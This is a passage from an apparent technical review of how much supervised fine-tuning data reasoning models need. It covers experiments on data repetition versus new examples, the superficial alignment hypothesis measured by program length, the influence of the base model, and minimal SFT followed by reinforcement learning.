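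OpenThinker-7B is also an old baseline. It averages about 54 on the four tests in Guha and colleagues' evaluations, which use only the first half of AIME 2025. The same student model averages 68 after training on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples and 76 after all 1.2 million. QwQ-32B wrote both the OpenThoughts3 traces and the 5,000 from SFTProbe, so a better teacher can't explain why the OpenThoughts3 traces lead to higher scores. OpenThinker-7B's 114,000 examples also covered code and science, while the SFTProbe model trained on mathematics alone.

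A medical experiment compares selection methods more cleanly, because every method chose 1,000 examples from the same 23,000 finished traces. SFTProbe beat the best competing method by 1.1 points when the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and roughly tied with it when the student was Qwen2.5-7B. When Jin and colleagues instead generated 1,000 new traces with QwQ-32B, the student came within 0.6 points of one trained on all 23,000. They report that this closed 76% of the gap between random sampling and the full set, which implies that a random 1,000 examples trailed the full set by only about 2.5 points. Medical question answering, at least on these tests, seems to need few examples regardless of how they are chosen.

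### What developers do

Developers of general reasoning models have mostly chosen large sets. DeepSeek trained its distilled 7B Qwen model on 800,000 examples, and Nvidia used 3.9 million for its 8B Nemotron Nano, counting both SFT and reinforcement learning data. The Olmo 3 recipe, reused for Olmo Hybrid in 2026, falls between the two in number of examples.

These choices are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because a developer may want millions of examples to cover chat, safety and tool use as well as mathematics, or may have the compute and see no reason to risk a smaller set. A large dataset also doesn't guarantee a good result. Guha and colleagues ran twelve tests, on which DeepSeek's 7B model averaged 42.9, the Qwen model they trained on AM's 1.4 million examples averaged 42.1, and OpenThinker3-7B, trained on 1.2 million examples, averaged 55.3.

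## Whether repeating a small dataset can replace a large one

Models trained on larger datasets are usually also trained for longer. Raghavendra and colleagues trained every model for three epochs, so a model with 100 examples made 300 example passes, while one with 7,500 made 22,500. Any improvement over that range could come from the additional problems, the 75-fold increase in training, or both. The same uncertainty applies to most of the other skill curves.

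A team with only 100 examples could train for as long as a team with 7,500 by going through its examples 225 times. If that worked as well, the team wouldn't need the other 7,400 examples.

### The same number of updates with fewer examples

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on long reasoning traces in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They started from the SFT data for the 7B Olmo 3 Think model, kept the first turn of each conversation and dropped any example over 10,000 tokens. They then drew random subsets from the rest, doubling in size from 200 to 51,200 examples, each containing all the smaller ones.

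Each run used a batch size of one and an update budget (its total number of updates) of at most 51,200, enough for one epoch on the largest subset or 256 on the smallest. The runs covered three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and training started again from the base model for every combination of epochs and examples.

Every column below uses the full 51,200 updates. The scores are average accuracy over 16 attempts at each AIME problem and four at each GPQA question.

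| Model | Test | 1 epoch, 51,200 examples | 2 epochs, 25,600 | 4 epochs, 12,800 | 8 epochs, 6,400 | 16 epochs, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | AIME24 | 17.7 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 42.3 |
| Olmo3-7B | AIME 2025 | 22.3 | 24.8 | 29.2 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
| Olmo3-7B | GPQA | 11.5 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME24 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 20.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
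| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 21.6 | 25.4 | 35.6 | 41.9 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME24 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 23.5 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 13.1 | 21.1 | 29.7 | 40.5 | 39.3 |

Scores roughly double or better from left to right in every row, even though the number of updates stays the same. The number of updates is therefore not all that matters, and new examples are not always worth more than repeated ones. Olmo3-7B did about as well with still fewer examples, averaging 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600, against 17% after one epoch on 51,200. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, even though AIME has only 30 problems a year.

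### Memorisation and wrong answers

The improvement coincided with memorisation. Kopiczko and colleagues measured memorisation as token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training responses for which the model's top prediction is correct. In the next table, each score is the average over the three tests, and the update budget is again 51,200 throughout.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B score | Olmo3-7B token accuracy | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-8B token accuracy | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B token accuracy |
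|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 15.0 | 76.6 | 8.4 | 76.6 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 84.2 | 21.8 | 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 33.4 | 91.6 | 29.1 | 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 97.7 | 25.7 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Gains stop at about the point where the model has memorized its training set. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest using token accuracy to decide when to stop adding epochs. Judged by their rising loss on held-out traces, these models are badly overfitted, yet their test scores improve. Zhou and colleagues saw the same mismatch with LIMA. Repetition also caused less forgetting of general knowledge. Many epochs on 200 examples lowered MMLU scores less than one epoch on a larger set with the same number of updates.

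The paper's headline result, that training on 400 examples 128 times beat training on 51,200 examples once by 12 to 26 points, is for Olmo3-7B, the model whose scores held up best under repetition. Qwen3-4B did best with 6,400 examples and scored less than half as much with 400. Because the number of epochs rises as the number of examples falls in each column of the table, we can't tell whether the decline came from too many passes or too few problems. A developer who trained Qwen3-4B on 400 examples for 128 epochs would get a poor model.

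Memorising wrong answers did no obvious harm either. Kopiczko and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, split the traces by whether the final answer was correct, and trained Olmo3-7B on each group for 6,400 updates. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on wrong traces scored higher than the one trained on correct traces on AIME 2024 (40.0 against 37.3) and GPQA (29.3 against 23.4), and slightly lower on AIME 2025 (33.3 against 34.2). They suggest that wrong traces come from harder problems, which may make up for the mistakes. The result is consistent with Muennighoff and colleagues' decision to keep incorrect solutions in s1, and makes it less likely that repetition works by teaching the model particular facts or methods.

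### Learning to finish

Unfinished answers explain much of the gap. The models had up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and those trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% for those trained for 32 epochs. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero, however good its reasoning was.

Kopiczko and colleagues counted how many of Olmo3-7B's attempts on GPQA finished and how many of those were right. The totals are a little higher than the GPQA scores in their main results.

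| Epochs | Examples | Attempts finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

When the one-epoch model finished an attempt, it was right about as often as the others. GPQA questions have four options, so random guesses on its unfinished attempts would have raised its score to about 31%, closing roughly two-thirds of the gap to the 16-epoch model.

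The remaining third of the gain may come from better reasoning. The one-epoch model probably finished the easier questions, while the 16-epoch model finished almost all the questions and was still right 40.6% of the time. AIME has no such breakdown, and guesses there are rarely right, so it's hard to say how much of the gain in mathematics is real skill.

Learning to finish an answer is still useful, and training once on 51,200 different traces did not teach it reliably. But if most of the advantage comes from learning when to stop, repetition is making up for a specific fault in short training, and the result is weaker evidence of how much new problems help a model that has already learned to stop.

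### A fairer test for the large set

The experiment's learning rates favour the large set. Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's rate by trying several on the one-epoch run with 51,200 examples, then reused it for every other run. Training repeatedly on a small set might have outperformed the large set by more if its learning rate had been tuned separately.

The subsets were also random, so the result doesn't support careful curation. Olmo3-7B reached its plateau with only 400 examples from a large automated pipeline, which is consistent with the case LIMA and LIMO make for small datasets. But nobody chose those examples for quality, beyond the filtering that Ettinger and colleagues had already applied to the whole pool.

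More examples still helped when the teacher was good. With traces from Qwen3-8B, increasing the budget from 6,400 updates to 25,600 raised the best pass rate, the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts, from 55.0% to 66.6%. Both runs lasted 16 epochs, so the larger one used 1,600 examples instead of 400. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the best pass rate fell from 54.0% to 49.5%, apparently because the larger set gave the model more poor traces to imitate.

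The study's most important limitation is that it never trained on a large set for several epochs. Each run had one GPU for at most 24 hours, and training on the 51,200 examples lasted a single epoch. Olmo 3's developers made two passes over more than two million examples, and the OpenThoughts3 models typically trained for five epochs at each dataset size. For a team that has enough compute to repeat a large set, the choice between repetition and new data is partly artificial, because it can do both.

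Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, came closer to testing this. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates per run on mathematics traces generated by Qwen3-32B. One run went through about 20,000 examples once, another went through 2,500 examples eight times, and a third went through all 20,000 eight times. The third run used a batch size of 256 instead of 32 to keep the number of updates equal.

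| Training | Example passes | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 examples, 1 epoch | 20,000 | 92.9 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, 8 epochs | 20,000 | 94.9 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, 8 epochs | 160,000 | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

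With the amount of training held equal, repeating a small set again beats a single pass over a large one, this time on a larger model and at a more ordinary batch size. But repeating the large set gives the best scores. On AIME24, replacing one pass over the full set with eight passes over an eighth of it adds 13.7 points, and making eight passes over the full set adds another 4.3. On LiveCodeBench, the same two steps add 6.3 and 3.4 points, although the training data were all mathematics.

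The comparison between the second and third runs may overstate the value of new examples, because the third run processed eight times as many traces and used larger batches, which make each update less noisy. These runs are still the best evidence on how repeating examples and adding new ones combine, and they suggest that a team with a fixed pool of traces should train for more epochs before collecting more traces.

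Ren and colleagues also followed the models during training and found that, early on, responses became very long and some scores fell below the base model's, particularly in subjects outside mathematics. With more updates, the responses shortened and the scores recovered. This fits the evidence on unfinished answers, and it may explain why Guha and colleagues' models got worse at code after training on 3,000 traces or fewer. Guha and colleagues' runs on 1,000 traces had fewer updates than one epoch of Ren and colleagues' training at batch size 256.

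Ren and colleagues found that training for 16 epochs did no harm when the learning rate decayed normally. They saw broad damage, including in mathematics, only when they also doubled the learning rate and kept it constant.

### Shorter responses need more new examples

Most of the Tülu data consist of ordinary answers that show little reasoning, and repeating them seems to stop helping much sooner. Lambert and colleagues had already found no benefit from training beyond two epochs on the Tülu 2 mixture.

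O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar figure using four sets of customer data at Baseten, a company that adapts models for businesses. Training beyond about two epochs raised held-out loss, did not improve response quality, and made the models worse at following general instructions. Tripling the number of new examples lowered the loss in every experiment, but training for more than about two epochs was still not worthwhile.

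Kopiczko and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust held-out loss. But here judged quality on the customers' own tasks also stayed flat, so loss isn't the only evidence for the two-epoch limit. These are narrow business tasks, though, and a company's own research on its customers' data is hard for others to check.

Repetition has a similarly low limit in pretraining. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and found the lowest test loss at about four epochs for web text and about three for code. Long reasoning traces are the exception, since models can train on them for 16 or more epochs without harm.

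Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, tested directly whether the amount of working in a response changes the value of repetition. They generated arithmetic problems that chain together many additions, subtractions and multiplications, then wrote the solutions in three formats. Suppose a problem starts from 1, multiplies by 3 and then multiplies by 4:

| Format | What the response shows |
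|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3, then 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Composed | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Implicit | 3 × 4 = 12 |

A composed solution lists every operation but leaves out the intermediate value. An implicit solution also leaves out the first operation, so the model must work out the 3 without writing anything down.

Matsutani and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on problems with 32 to 104. One set of runs used 384,000 examples for one epoch and another used 6,000 examples for 64 epochs, so both had 8,000 updates. Using new examples instead of repeating old ones improved accuracy more for the two compressed formats than for explicit solutions.

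Training on the 6,000 examples for 64 epochs instead of one improved the composed format but made the implicit one worse on the longer problems. The models trained on repeated data could still do well on problems of the lengths they had trained on, so they had probably learned shortcuts that worked only at those lengths.

It makes sense that repetition works better with full traces, because each step is a small, general operation that the model can reuse elsewhere. A compressed step combines several operations into one result, so the model needs many different examples to infer the missing operations. If this carries over to real data, it would help explain why scores kept rising with new examples in the Tülu experiments, whose worked solutions are much shorter than Olmo 3's traces.

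That condition is doubtful because the task is synthetic. Each problem is a single chain of operations, and solving it doesn't require searching for a method or correcting a mistake. A generator can also produce endless new problems of equal quality, which a team collecting real mathematics problems cannot do.

Matsutani and colleagues rewrote 5,586 solutions from MATH in the two compressed formats and found that Qwen2.5-7B learned more slowly from them. They compared the formats at half an epoch, one epoch and two epochs of the same run, so the result shows that compressed solutions need more training but not whether that training has to use new problems.

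### When training continues

All these comparisons end with SFT, while Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go on to further training stages. Yu and colleagues conclude in their survey that reasoning SFT needs enough optimisation when it is the final stage, but too much can be undesirable when reinforcement learning follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that models trained for more epochs can lead after SFT and then fall behind after reinforcement learning on the same skill.

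*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tests the effect of later training unrelated to reasoning. Sheikh first trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solves about 95% of the test problems, on its own correct solutions to other mathematics problems. This training could add almost nothing, so any later difference between the models should come from how the solutions were presented.

Each model trained for 140 updates, with 32 examples per update. The first trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 different solutions once each. The third trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different correct solution each time. Sheikh then trained every model further and tested it on 221 problems from MATH500.

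| Reasoning data | Before later training | After one epoch of ordinary instructions | After 20 harsh updates on instructions | After 20 harsh updates on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480 solutions, seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

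The second column of results is closest to what a released model might go through, because the harsh updates used three times the normal learning rate. Even there, the model trained on repeated text lost more than nine points, while the others barely changed. The model trained on new solutions saw just as few problems and was not harmed, which suggests that the repeated text caused the loss. OpenThoughts3 already supplies varied solutions, with sixteen answers to each question.

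The effect went in the same direction in every repeat of the experiment, including those with another model's traces and on two other models, but its size varied widely. In the harsh instruction test, the extra loss ranged from about 13 to 61 points. A version of the model trained on each solution only 3.3 times on average was almost unharmed. For comparison, s1 trained for five epochs and LIMO for fifteen.

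Five updates on 160 new reasoning examples restored nearly all the lost accuracy, and mixing a few of the original solutions into a gentler later training stage prevented the loss. Sheikh used LoRA, which trains small added sets of weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

In another experiment, repetition did worse than varied data before any later training began. Sheikh trained the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which the base model did only 0.2% of the time. After the same number of updates, the model trained on repeated solutions solved 37.9% of the test problems, while the model that saw many different problems once each solved 66.3%. The model that saw new solutions to the same few problems scored in between.

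## What the need for more data says about pretraining and post-training

Sheikh's model may have learned from its training examples how to multiply in base 7, or it may have already known the method and learned to write it out briefly enough to fit the token limit. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and the same ambiguity applies to most of the curves that rise with the number of examples.

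Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis read those curves as evidence that post-training builds ability. Raghavendra and colleagues, whose models made fewer reasoning errors as the training set grew, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Defenders reply that the amount of data needed shows how hard an ability is to bring out, not whether the model already has it.

Nathan Lambert, the Tülu 3 report's first author, agrees with part of each view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the hypothesis wrong and says that a few thousand examples mostly improve a narrow set of chat evaluations. But he also thinks that post-training mainly extracts potential from the base model. He compares this to Formula 1 teams, which start the year with a new chassis and engine and then gain most of their speed by refining everything around them. One of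 his examples is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers updated only the post-training.

Scores improved with up to 14.3 million training examples from OpenMathInstruct 2, which looks like a counterexample. Lambert addresses this in an earlier version of the argument, Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He answers that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can reach far higher scores. This is a good argument against collecting 14 million examples, but a weaker one for elicitation, because a model learning something entirely new could also make most of its progress early.

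Lambert has since narrowed his claim in the September 2026 version of the book, where he expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter post-training recipes because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the base model, and single experiments in more recent research take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Compute use is at best indirect evidence against the theory, because bringing out an existing ability could also take a lot of compute.

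### Counting what a model learns in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy can rise with more data whether training elicits a skill or teaches it. A latent skill and an absent one can also produce the same score before training. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from its examples:

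$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L*_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum, measured in bits, is how much more loss the model accumulates during training than it would have if it had started at its final level of skill.

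Suppose two models both start at a loss of 5 bits per example and finish at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after ten examples, so its loss above the final level adds up to about 40 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, and its total is about 2,000 bits. The first model looks much more like one that already had the skill.

The paper develops the idea through toy models, so it doesn't settle the question for mathematics or code. EDL also depends on held-out loss, which rose while benchmark scores improved in the runs where Kopiczko and colleagues repeated the data most. Judged by EDL, a model from such a run could appear to have lost ability when it had become more useful.

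Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a measure that starts from the benchmark score. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a target score δ as the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights θ:

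$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program now has to supply only what the model lacks. A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most *b* bits reaches the score δ (*C*(*T*_δ | θ) ≤ *b*). In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a pretrained model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to many useful and complex tasks, with a small *b* and a high δ.

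No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. The team therefore searched for short programs. They counted the Python script and whatever it stores, but not the standard software libraries.

### Grade-school mathematics on Olmo3-7B

The team tried three ways of adapting Olmo3-7B to GSM8K, starting from the checkpoint at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The training examples came from MetaMath, an expanded version of the GSM8K training set with 395,000 examples.

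| What the program stores | How it adapts the model | Program lengths at which it works best |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Shows the model a few examples before each question | Shortest, with modest gains |
| Training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them before the test | Medium |
| Adapter weights | Adds small trained matrices to the model's layers | Longest, with the highest scores |

Some programs use a language model to compress the text they store. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 takes up about 0.15 bits, while one with a probability of 0.01 takes up 6.6. A 200-token solution in which every token had a probability of 0.9 would need about 30 bits, roughly the space of four letters in an ordinary text file. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much a dataset adds, because a thousand solutions that the model already predicts well may contain less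 new information than a few dozen unfamiliar ones.

The best program scored 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with the pretrained weights. Reaching 67.6% took 5 million bits, or about 625 kilobytes, and programs of 12.5 kilobytes were still far below the maximum. After the model's full post-training, program length made little difference beyond about 1.25 kilobytes, so the program needed for a strong score was about 500 times shorter.

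The larger Olmo3-32B gives the hypothesis its best support. The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help, yet a 4,358-bit program brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. That is about 545 bytes, most of them code for running the model. This is too little information to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the skill, and the program only had to show it how to answer.

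A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a single ImageNet image, raised the score to 78.4%. The extra six points required a program about 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did little better. The model had most of the ability from the start and its score saturated slowly, as the defenders had said could happen.

Getting the best scores from a pretrained model can require megabytes or gigabytes. Olmo3-7B needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on precise instruction following. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%.

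The gigabyte figure probably overstates how much the model had to learn. Storing all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 6 gigabytes, so the best program was very likely a complete set of retrained weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the GSM8K training data at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. In principle, a program less than a thousandth as long could produce the same weights by storing that data and repeating the training run.

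### What each side can claim

Defenders of the hypothesis can say that pretraining supplies nearly everything a model needs for a respectable GSM8K score. Critics can say that the remaining points are hard to gain, and that a user who types a plain question gets very little from an ability that takes a 625-kilobyte program to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accommodate the results of Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in their definition, so a pretrained model can be easy to adapt to a score of 70% but hard to adapt to 90%.

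They interpret the shorter programs after post-training as evidence that it elicits pretrained knowledge. But programs would also become shorter if post-training had taught the skill from scratch, because a model can use a newly learned skill without help. Stronger evidence for elicitation is that the pretrained model could already reach 67.6% with a modest program. For SmolLM3, the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training. No program they tried got the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4%, so the additional 24 points may well reflect new ability.

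Some of the change may come from a middle phase of training rather than post-training, because the pretrained checkpoints predate both. SmolLM3 processed another 3.2 trillion tokens in that middle phase, compared with 37.5 billion in post-training. Both models' post-training data also included material made for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the shorter programs.

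The hypothesis also remains partly informal, because nobody has said how small *b* must be or how high δ must be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. Mathematics, for example, is superficial if 151 kilobytes counts as small and 78% counts as high, but not if the required score is 95%. The definition also requires the task to be complex without a model, and they have no good way to estimate that complexity.

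Defining superficial knowledge differently can reverse this conclusion. Chen and colleagues had earlier defined it as what a model can do after training only its final output layer, and by that standard GSM8K requires more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this method on Olmo3-7B and found that it produced long programs and low scores. These results therefore reflect the limits of adapting a model through its output layer more than the limits of what the model knows.

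LIMA's practical claim was about the number of examples, not program length. At an assumed two bits per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take up about 190 kilobytes. A much larger set of predictable solutions could take up less, so a task can be superficial as measured by program length and still need many examples.

### How the base model changes the amount of SFT data needed

If SFT mostly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining, the same dataset should produce very different results on different base models. Tülu 3 tested this by training four base models on its full mixture.

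| Base model | Developer | MATH score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 31.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 53.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Alibaba | 56.4 | 86.3 |

Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had extra mathematics in its pretraining, scores higher on MATH than a Llama model ten times its size. It leads Llama 3.1 8B by 24.9 points. By comparison, the mixture's 334,252 mathematics examples added 8.0 points to Llama's score in the team's ablation.

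Llama and Qwen differ in much more than their mathematics data, so comparing the two Qwen models is fairer. The extra mathematics pretraining raises scores by 7.0 points on MATH and 7.1 on GSM8K. The MATH gain is about the same as Llama's gain from all the mathematics examples in the mixture.

A better starting point can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for a given score. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the better base model for a task stayed ahead at every dataset size, and that the curves never crossed. Their power law, *P* = *aD*^(1/*b*), shows what this could mean for the size of a dataset (*b* is now the constant that sets how flat the curve is). Solving for the number of examples *D* that gives a target score *P* yields

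$$D = \left(\frac{P}{a}\right)^b$$

If better pretraining raises *a* by 20% and leaves *b* unchanged, the number of examples needed falls by a factor of 1.2^*b*. With the fitted value of *b* for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, 7.66, that factor is about four, so training the better model on 1,000 examples would give the same score as training the weaker one on 4,000. Real models may differ in *b* as well, but the flatter the curve, the more examples better pretraining replaces.

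The success of a small curated set therefore depends partly on the base model. After training on the same LIMO examples, the older Qwen1.5 scored far below Qwen2.5. The selection can also be specific to a model. Muennighoff and colleagues used Qwen models to screen out easy questions for s1, which makes sense when training another Qwen model, but the same filter may remove the problems a weaker base model could have learned from.

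Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one on a general corpus alone and the others on a mix containing 20% reasoning data. They then fine-tuned each model on 4.8 million reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning.

The models with early reasoning data kept their advantage, which reached 19% on expert-level benchmarks by the end. More intensive SFT didn't let the model without that data catch up. Adding more SFT data of mixed quality did not improve average results and lowered mathematics results by 5%. Adding a small amount of high-quality data (0.4%) helped consistently.

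This is better evidence than a comparison between companies' models, because the team controlled the pretraining data. But the reasoning data added during pretraining consisted of questions and answers like those developers normally use for SFT. The result shows that such data can help more in pretraining than afterwards, but not that a model can learn to reason without such data. The amount was also large, since 20% of a trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens of worked answers.

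Akter and colleagues also found that adding high-quality data to an already diverse pretraining mix made little immediate difference, but after SFT the model led by a further 4%. A base model's benchmark scores may therefore not reflect how much SFT can improve it.

### Reinforcement learning after minimal SFT

With reinforcement learning, a model can also improve by training on its own attempts instead of copying a teacher. If it can develop reasoning this way, SFT may need to supply only enough examples to get it started.

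Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how few fine-tuning examples are enough for OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter base model. They wrote "form-only" examples that showed the layout of an answer and almost no reasoning. Each contained a simple sum such as 26 + 760, one line of working between markers, and the result. In another version the results were wrong, such as 26 for 655 + 115. The smallest set had eight examples, which gave eight updates over four epochs.

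They then trained the model on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each problem and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

| SFT before reinforcement learning | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7 |
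| GSM8K solutions, all corrupted | About 60 |
| 8 form-only examples, correct sums | 60.9 |
| 8 form-only examples, wrong sums | 69.3 |
| Best form-only set | 69.8 |

SFT on correct solutions alone gave 43.6%, and SFT on corrupted ones averaged 13.8%, but reinforcement learning brought both to about the same level. The model can't have learned to solve word problems from eight incorrect sums. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught form and reinforcement learning taught function.

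The way GRPO works helps explain why form matters so much. If all the sampled answers to a problem fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing about which to prefer. For a model that succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight is correct is

$$1 - (1 - p)^8$$

At a success rate of 1%, this is about 8%. At 22%, roughly OLMo-2-1B's accuracy before training, it is 86%. A model that can produce the right answer but fails to print it in the required place could stay near the lower figure, and a few examples of the layout can fix that. The formula also shows why pretraining still matters, since the method has nothing to reinforce if the model never reaches a correct answer.

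Formatting probably explains part of the gap between no SFT and minimal SFT, even at test time. The evaluator accepted an answer only if it followed an exact marker, and the model without SFT produced badly formatted responses. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, and the other models' lead shrank to less than ten points. Minimal SFT seems to have made correct, readable answers much more frequent without greatly widening the range of problems the model could solve.

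The advantage of form-only examples over real solutions is less certain. Among the smallest sets, those with wrong sums beat those with correct sums by more than eight points for no obvious reason, so chance may have a large effect on individual results. But nearly all the form-only sets did better than all 361 versions of the GSM8K solutions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Misra and colleagues suggest that detailed solutions narrow the strategies a model explores during reinforcement learning.

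They also report almost no correlation between scores before and after reinforcement learning, and suggest that developers could worry less about errors in SFT data. The lack of correlation supports this advice only weakly. After reinforcement learning, no model trained on a corrupted version of the GSM8K data scored more than 1.83 points below the model trained on the correct version, so there was little difference for the earlier scores to predict.

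Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model and one easy benchmark. Liu and colleagues used a 7B model and harder problems, and found that models with better scores after SFT stayed ahead after reinforcement learning, though by a smaller margin. On contest problems that a model almost never solves, SFT on worked solutions may make the first successes possible.

Even after a small SFT set, reinforcement learning uses a lot of data. OLMo-2-1B generated eight solutions per step for 40,000 steps, or about 320,000 in total, and training required thousands of problems with known answers. The study is a good reason to try a very small SFT set first for skills that a program can check and the base model sometimes gets right. Its results don't show whether this would work for general chat and safety, which make up about a quarter of the Tülu 3 mixture and mostly lack answers that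 a program can check.
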